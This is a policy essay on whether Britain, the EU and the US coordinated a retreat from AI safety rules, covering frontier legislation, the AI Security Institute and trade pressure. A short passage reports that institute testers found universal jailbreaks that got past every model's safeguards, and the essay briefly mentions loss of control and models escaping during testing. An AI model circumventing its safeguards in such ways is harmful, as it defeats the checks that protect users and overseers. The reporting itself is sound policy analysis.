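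*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found in November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists ten gaps. For example, ministers cannot require access to a model or stop its deployment, and developers have no general duty to report serious incidents or provide evidence of safety before release. The committee wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, alongside more targeted rules.

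Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the UK government was struggling that autumn to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty.

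Britain had no legal duties on frontier AI developers to repeal, but ministers had promised to introduce some. Nearly two years later, a senior minister spoke against such duties, which is a retreat from that promise. It was reasonable in 2025 to argue that the bill was merely late, but that argument is now much weaker, though Narayan's words are compatible with narrower laws.

#### Would a law cost Britain access?

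Reynolds mainly argues that developers might respond to a British law by withholding their best models. He also thinks that no country can pass an effective law alone, and *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his view that legislating would not simply remove the risks. Most frontier developers are in the US or China, so Britain could lose useful technology without making it any safer elsewhere. Constantin adds, citing the Guardian, that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

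*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU's AI law is much stricter than the UK's, yet the difference is only four percentage points, and other European laws may explain part of it. On these figures, a frontier law might delay some products but would be unlikely to keep most of them out of the market.

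Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies would lose less by leaving it. A delay of a few weeks could also matter to people who need the newest model to find security flaws before attackers do. The fear of losing access is therefore a better reason to write a narrow law and recognise tests that developers already carry out for other governments than to have no law at all. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wants testing before release to become the norm. Companies could achieve this voluntarily if all of them took part.

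### A new power in a cyber security bill

While ministers argued over a frontier law, they were also seeking powers over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities from cyberattacks. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would explore using the bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, and named loss of control as one of the risks it wanted to cover.

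A week later ministers tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it aims to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. She says that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if it is abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and apply sanctions. She objects that ministers introduced such a wide power at the last stage for major changes, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

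Both descriptions can be right, because a broad power may have modest first uses. The bill would let ministers set duties in later regulations. If ministers use the power fully, Britain could gain incident reporting and some access to models, two of the things the committee found missing. But the power would probably apply to developers through the essential services that rely on their models, so it would do little about a model that escapes during testing, before any hospital or power station has used it.

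### The AI Security Institute

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, notes that the British institute changed its name on 14 February 2025. Ministers said that the institute would no longer focus on freedom of speech or bias, which had been part of its original remit. This was a small loss of capacity. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images.

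The AI Security Institute has kept working on loss of control and on some of AI's effects on society. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee as they improve. In June it released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in speech and text across five languages. It has also published some of its evaluation software, so other governments and researchers can run similar tests without building everything themselves.

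Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, gives a mixed account of safety. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to hours. Yet they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but probably not a determined criminal group, which could share the method once it found one.

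Models have also become more capable. Constantin reports the institute's finding that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours. Better safeguards may therefore leave people no safer overall if the models behind them can do more damage.

Narayan told Computer Weekly that testing lets the institute find weaknesses and work with developers to fix them before many people use a system. This depends on companies giving the institute early access. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee this access, or that a company will act if the institute thinks its model is more dangerous than the company does. Such disagreements are the hardest case for a voluntary system because the company may lose money by acting on the institute's concerns.

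Ministers had promised in January 2025 to put the institute on a statutory footing. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes going further and making it an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. Officials fear that companies might then show its scientists less. The government could partly avoid this by giving legal powers to a separate body and leaving research and testing to the institute, though developers might still worry about what information the two shared.

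### The Treasury's security package

The government has been much readier to spend money than to pass a law. HM Treasury announced £415 million of security measures in October 2026:

| Measure | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detect biological threats and develop treatments |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Test models, study risks and develop technical standards |
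| NERV Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find security flaws in infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences |

The institute's extra £120 million is more than the £100 million it started with. Britain has gained capacity since its growth plan, because the institute can hire more people and test more models, as long as developers keep supplying the models.

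About 71% of the package pays for defences against what other people might do with AI. These defences could be very useful, particularly against open-weight models from abroad, which British law could not recall. They also work when a developer refuses to cooperate, but they do nothing to make that developer test its model more carefully or delay a dangerous release.

OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice the laboratory's £100 million in public funding, although credits cost a developer less than cash. The laboratory needs good models to look for biological threats, and its scientists may learn a lot from using them. The arrangement also gives ministers a further reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

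## Whether the governments coordinated

The three plans came out within about six months of each other, and around the same time each government dropped, delayed or backed away from a rule on AI safety. Governments often adopt similar policies without agreeing to, so these similarities alone don't prove that the three coordinated. Political scientists have ways to tell the possible causes apart.

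### How policies spread between countries

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, ask why so many countries privatised state companies, opened their markets and became democracies in the late twentieth century. They use "diffusion" for cases where other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decision, and they distinguish four mechanisms:

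- **Coercion:** a powerful government uses threats or rewards to make a weaker one adopt a policy that it would otherwise resist.
- **Competition:** a government changes its rules because it fears losing investment or exports to a rival that has already changed its own.
- **Learning:** a government sees evidence that a policy worked elsewhere and comes to believe that it would work at home.
- **Emulation:** a government copies its peers or follows expert opinion, without really knowing whether the policy works.

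The null hypothesis is that each government decided independently. Policy diffusion is usually uncoordinated, so an explicit agreement is a separate possibility. Only agreement and coercion count as coordination here. Competition also puts governments under pressure, but from investors who could go elsewhere rather than from another government's demands.

These explanations predict different things:

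| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Changes follow a joint commitment | Changes match the agreed text |
| Coercion | Changes follow a demand or threat | The stronger government gets what it asked for, mostly from countries that depend on it |
| Competition | Changes soon follow a rival's move | Measures that attract investors, mostly in countries that compete for the same investment |
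| Learning | Changes follow measurable success elsewhere | The measures that worked |
| Emulation | Changes follow a peer's example, successful or not | Similar language and goals, even in countries that cannot carry them out |
| Independent choice | Changes follow events at home, or a shock that affects everyone | Measures that fit each country's own problems |

Anyone who alleges coercion has to identify the government responsible and show that it wanted the policy and how it exerted influence. Even then the case may be unclear. Simmons and colleagues cite research suggesting that some governments take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want someone else to impose unpopular conditions. A minister who already disliked a bill might likewise welcome foreign pressure to drop it.

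Two studies that looked only at rich countries found no evidence of coercion. Duane Swank found that competition for investment spread the American corporate tax reform of 1986, especially to countries whose economies worked like America's. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments cut public-sector jobs after seeing evidence that this helped growth, and heavily discounted evidence that it did not. Similar policies in rich countries can therefore have causes other than coercion. But these studies cover a period when the US rarely threatened its closest allies with tariffs over their technology laws, so they are an imperfect guide to 2025.

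### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The Commission announces its AI factories |
| July 2024 | British ministers commission Clifford's plan |
| September 2024 | Draghi reports on European competitiveness |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the US election |
| 13 January 2025 | The UK publishes its plan |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order |
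| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders an American plan |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance and von der Leyen speak in Paris |
| 9 April 2025 | The EU publishes its plan |
| 23 July 2025 | The US publishes its plan |

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned the British plan months before Trump's election, so pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain why Britain wanted a growth plan. Kyle confirmed the plan's dates in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025).

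Ministers had about ten weeks after Trump's election to adjust the text. The obvious change to please him would have been to drop the promised frontier AI law, but their response to Clifford repeated the promise in firmer terms. Kyle told Parliament that Britain had "led the world on AI safety" and now had a responsibility to lead on AI's opportunities too, presenting growth as an addition to the safety work.

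Most of the European plan also predates Trump's return. Kumar and Chhangani trace it to Draghi's report, the AI Act and von der Leyen's campaign for the Commission presidency, and contrast this long public discussion with Washington's frequent changes of direction. The American plan came last, so it cannot have inspired the other two.

Kumar and Chhangani note that China's "AI Plus" initiative also promotes AI in public services and industry. This makes coordination look less necessary as an explanation for the similarities, since China would hardly have joined an American scheme when the White House wanted to beat it. More likely, all of them were responding to the rapid improvement of AI and the huge sums companies had begun investing in it.

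The governments probably did not learn from one another's plans, because none had produced results by the time the next appeared. Draghi did draw lessons from America's longer record of success in technology, and Clifford borrowed ideas from DARPA, Japan and Singapore. Imitation may explain some of the shared vocabulary, including the words "action plan" in all three titles.

These dates are good evidence that the governments did not coordinate their plans. They are much weaker evidence against coordination on safety rules, because after Trump took office, Britain delayed its frontier bill and the EU amended the AI Act. Contacts between the governments are more relevant to those decisions.

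### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, the third in a series that began at Bletchley. Vance opened his speech on 11 February by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and hold back a very promising technology (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said the US was writing an action plan to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", and invited other countries to follow that model "if it makes sense for your nations".

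Vance made an invitation on AI policy, but he came closer to making a demand about how foreign governments treat American technology companies. He said he was troubled by reports that those governments might tighten rules on the companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its data protection law, the GDPR.

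Von der Leyen said at the same summit that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was now time for action (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She announced that the EU would add €50 billion to the €150 billion pledged by investors and companies, bringing the InvestAI initiative to €200 billion. She also promised to cut red tape.

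Von der Leyen explicitly rejected the advice that Europe should copy others, though she sounds a little like Vance here. She wanted a "distinctive approach" based on industrial uses of AI, cooperation between countries and open-source models. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and said that safety was in the interest of business. The speech is better evidence of competition than of agreement, because she described how Europe could win a race against the US and China.

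#### Two refusals to sign

According to the Law Gazette, about 60 national governments, including China's, signed the summit's statement, as did the EU and the African Union. The statement committed them to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The US and the UK did not sign.

BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes the British government as saying that it agreed with "much of" the declaration, but that it had too little practical clarity on global governance and too little about the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer five months later and added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

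The US declined to explain its decision. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain thought the statement too vague while Vance opposed too much regulation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to see what the British government disagreed with in the statement. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing.

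Britain's refusal to sign the statement is weak evidence of a joint retreat, though ministers may well have wanted to avoid embarrassing Washington. The statement imposed no duties on companies, so the refusal took away no protections. The EU signed it, so the three governments did not all take the same position.

#### The British bill

The delay to Britain's frontier AI bill matters more, because it affected a promised duty. In early 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had postponed the bill until at least the summer. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeats the sources' claim that ministers did so to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, raised the same concern.

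City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* gives a slightly different motive, reporting that ministers feared discouraging AI investment, particularly by American companies. That would mean Britain was competing for investors rather than yielding to coercion by Trump or obeying him in advance, though both motives may have played a part. No public document shows Washington asking Britain to delay the bill, and the claim about Trump rests on anonymous sources. That claim is still the most direct evidence that one of the three governments changed its AI safety policy because of another.

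### The US–EU trade statement

The US had considerable power over Europe's chip supply in 2025. Kumar and Chhangani explain that Biden's administration issued a rule that January restricting exports of advanced chips to many European countries. Trump's administration repealed the rule, and the EU agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips as part of a trade deal. In the joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU also said it planned to adopt security requirements like America's, to keep technology from reaching "destinations of concern".

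The EU and the US coordinated by agreement on chips and security. On digital rules, they promised only to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees. The statement did not mention the AI Act.

The omission is informative because the same statement named several other European laws. For example, the EU promised to try to stop its corporate sustainability rules from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. American negotiators could therefore get written promises about particular European laws, but they did not get one about AI. They might have received a private assurance, but there is no public evidence of that.

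### American objections to EU rules

The Trump administration objected to European digital rules before and after that agreement. In January 2025 Trump called the EU's fines on American technology companies "a form of taxation", according to TechRepublic. The next month he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. Four days after the August trade statement, he threatened countries that had digital taxes or platform rules with chip export restrictions and more tariffs.

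Most of these complaints were about taxes, platforms and competition law, but at least one was a direct objection to an AI safety measure. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. This case is a good test of whether the US coerced the EU, because the demand was specific and the US had a strong interest in the result. The Commission published the code that July, and the legal duties behind it took effect on schedule in August.

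It is harder to tell whether the governments coordinated on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the AI Act. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that American technology companies and the US government were pressing for changes to the act. An EU official told the newspaper that the Commission had been in contact with the Trump administration about adjusting the law.

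The Omnibus doesn't match the American objection very well. The EU mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and European manufacturers and late technical standards also gave it reasons to do so. It kept the duties for frontier models, which fall mostly on American developers. American pressure may have made a delay easier to propose, but the European reasons better explain what the Omnibus changed.

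The US administration did not seem satisfied either. Days after the Commission published the Omnibus proposal, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told EU ministers in Brussels that they should rebalance their digital rules if they wanted lower steel and aluminium tariffs. He would have had less reason to ask for this if the two sides had already agreed on the Omnibus as a concession.

### The US–UK technology deal

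The closest the governments came to a written agreement on AI policy was the Tech Prosperity Deal, which the US and the UK signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as an informal memorandum of understanding. It covers nuclear energy, quantum technology and joint AI research. The two governments also agreed to promote exports of data centres and AI models, align policy and develop AI standards together. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure.

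The agreement between Britain and the US to align AI policy is coordination in the ordinary sense, but it came eight months after the British plan and two months after the American one, so it cannot have produced either. It didn't require Britain to drop its frontier bill or weaken its testing. The two governments planned closer work between their testing institutes, which if anything would increase their capacity to find dangerous models.

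#### A pause and new threats

In December 2025 American officials said they had paused the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal because of concerns about British digital regulation and food standards (Smout, 2025, *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*). Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, identifies the main disputes as food safety, the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Tax. That tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users.

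Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood reported in October that efforts to settle the disputes over the tax and online safety had stalled. Companies had also abandoned some of the investments linked to the deal.

Trump renewed the pressure that summer by threatening 100% tariffs over digital taxes, a threat his administration said was "not a bluff". Britain then signalled that it was willing to reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). According to Kirkwood, British officials talked of replacing the tax only once a global solution was in place. The government had shifted its position slightly but had not repealed the tax.

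Canada is an example of successful coercion. It rescinded its digital services tax in June 2025, within days of Trump's threat to suspend trade talks (Geist, *Digital Trade Alignment*, 2026). The demand was public and the threat was specific. Nobody has documented a similar sequence for an AI safety rule in Britain or the EU.

#### Reassurances before a change of prime minister

American pressure may also be less public. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to assure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms. According to Kirkwood, Burnham had previously suggested he would support stronger enforcement and abandon Starmer's "tech boosterism".

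In December 2026 Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new frontier AI law. One could reasonably suspect that the government was honouring its diplomats' reassurance, although that reassurance was about how Britain would treat American companies in general. Reynolds gave other reasons, including the risk that developers would withhold their best models. Those reasons still depend on American power, because most of the companies that might withhold models are American, but they concern what companies might do rather than what the US government had demanded.

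Britain seems to want good relations with both the US and the EU, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to follow Washington's AI policy in every case. In September 2026 the British and American defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, had suggested in June that Britain and the EU explore a technology partnership like the American one (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026). By November there were proposals for a UK–EU digital partnership covering AI and cybersecurity (Shepherd, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, 2026).

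### The same companies in three places

Similar policies can also result when the same companies lobby several governments. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), for example, lobbies in Washington, where it has its headquarters, and has attacked the EU's proposed cloud law. In December 2025 it complained from London that Britain had not said it would repeal its digital tax, although many countries were shelving or repealing theirs (CCIA, 2025).

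OpenAI also lobbied in all three places. In its March 2025 submission on the American plan, it asked for federal rules to override state AI laws and for broad freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It asked British ministers for similar freedom on copyright, and in the EU it took part in talks on the code for general-purpose models. It then signed the code, but Meta refused to, so even the largest American developers didn't always want the same thing.

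If three governments each gave the same company what it asked for, their policies would look coordinated even if their ministers had never spoken. The company's influence would be a serious problem for anyone who wants independent regulation, but it would not be coordination between governments.

A company can also ask its own government to put pressure on a foreign one. Meta's head of global affairs said the company would take its concerns about EU regulation directly to Trump, according to TechRepublic. OpenAI's submission urged Washington to work against attempts by "less innovative countries" to impose their legal regimes on American AI firms. Simmons and colleagues note that private actors sometimes play important roles in coercion.

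The public evidence shows more clearly what companies asked for than what they achieved. European companies also called for a pause in the AI Act, so its delay is not clear evidence of American companies' influence.

### Three interpretations

#### A joint retreat

The more serious claim of coordination is that the US led and the others followed; hardly anyone alleges a secret pact between the three governments. Some who believe the US led are pleased. R Street, a free-market think tank, welcomes the Paris speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, saying it rejected cautious European regulation and "reset the global dialogue". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, calls it a much-needed paradigm shift away from treating AI mainly as a safety issue. Onwurah and other critics of the British delay also saw American influence, but feared it.

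The best evidence that the governments coordinated is how much happened in a few days. On 11 February 2025, Vance spoke at the Paris AI summit, the US and the UK refused to sign the summit's statement, and the Commission adopted a work programme that listed its AI liability proposal for withdrawal. Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Reports followed that the UK had delayed its AI bill, and by the end of the year the Commission had proposed postponing much of the AI Act.

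The cluster of events is weaker evidence of coordination than it first appears. Officials prepare a Commission work programme over months, so the withdrawal can hardly have been a reaction to a speech given the day the programme came out. Trump's election may have influenced it, but the reason the Commission gave was domestic: there was no prospect of agreement. The new name in Britain was mostly a change of tone. The British bill and the Omnibus both have good explanations that don't involve Washington.

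#### Parallel competition

Kumar and Chhangani make the best case that the governments were rivals. They argue that the US and the EU have broadly similar goals but are "increasingly at odds" over how to achieve them. The US favours private investment and light rules, while the EU relies on public programmes and binding law. Kumar and Chhangani fear this gap will divide the West's approach to AI governance as competition with China grows.

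Competition for the same investors, chips and skilled people explains the most evidence. Each government wrote a plan to attract them. Competition also explains why Britain backed away from frontier rules while the EU kept them. Britain competes more directly than the EU for American AI investment, has a smaller market and had no existing law to defend. Swank found a similar pattern in tax policy, where countries with economies like America's followed its reforms most closely.

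A weak point of competition theory is its assumption that governments know how a rival's rules will affect investment. In 2025 nobody knew how much investment a frontier AI law would cost Britain. Ministers may have overestimated the risk, or used it to justify a decision they already preferred. When the rival can also threaten tariffs, a government may not know whether it is competing for investment or giving in to pressure.

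#### A rebalancing that keeps protections

Von der Leyen presented the European policy as a rebalancing that would reduce burdens on companies but keep the AI Act. According to DW, French president Emmanuel Macron told the Paris summit that he also wanted less red tape, but that AI needed regulation for people to trust it. Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain as less cautious than the EU, more willing to address risks than the US, and trying to find a course between them.

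Others saw Britain's position as diplomacy. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested the refusal to sign in Paris might be more about "rhetoric and signals" to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy. It noted that the government had recently issued a code on AI cybersecurity and still promised binding rules for the most powerful systems. Hersey (2025), in *The UK's AI plan aligns with both EU and US*, thought Britain's focus on domestic growth let it keep both the EU and the US happy, but asked whether the lack of regulation might harm British industry.

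This interpretation still fits the EU's frontier rules, which are in force, but it fits the EU's high-risk rules less well because they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is weaker for Britain now that a senior minister has rejected the promised law, although the AI Security Institute has more money than before. It fits the US worst, because Trump revoked the federal reporting duty before his officials had written any plan.

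### What evidence would show coordination

| Evidence | What exists |
|---|---|
| A signed agreement to weaken AI safety rules | None is public. The US–UK deal promises to align AI policy but does not name a safety rule to weaken. |
| A specific demand, followed by the change demanded | The US opposed the EU's code for general-purpose models, but the Commission published it. |
| Accounts from officials that one government changed its policy because of another | Labour sources said that ministers delayed the British bill to please Trump. An EU official confirmed talks with Washington about the AI Act. |
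| Changes that domestic reasons cannot explain | None is clear. Late standards help explain the EU's delay, and fear of losing investment or access to models helps explain Britain's. |

There is more evidence that the US influenced Britain than that it influenced the EU, and almost none that Britain and the EU coordinated. Even for Britain, the evidence of American influence is much stronger for one delayed bill than for the whole growth plan.

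Internal documents could change this assessment. A British cabinet paper advising ministers to drop the bill because of a threat from Washington would be strong evidence of coercion, while one discussing only investors would point to competition. British government papers normally stay closed for 20 years. Under EU law, people can request Commission documents much sooner, but the Commission can refuse if releasing them would harm international relations, and it would probably refuse to release its correspondence with the Trump administration.
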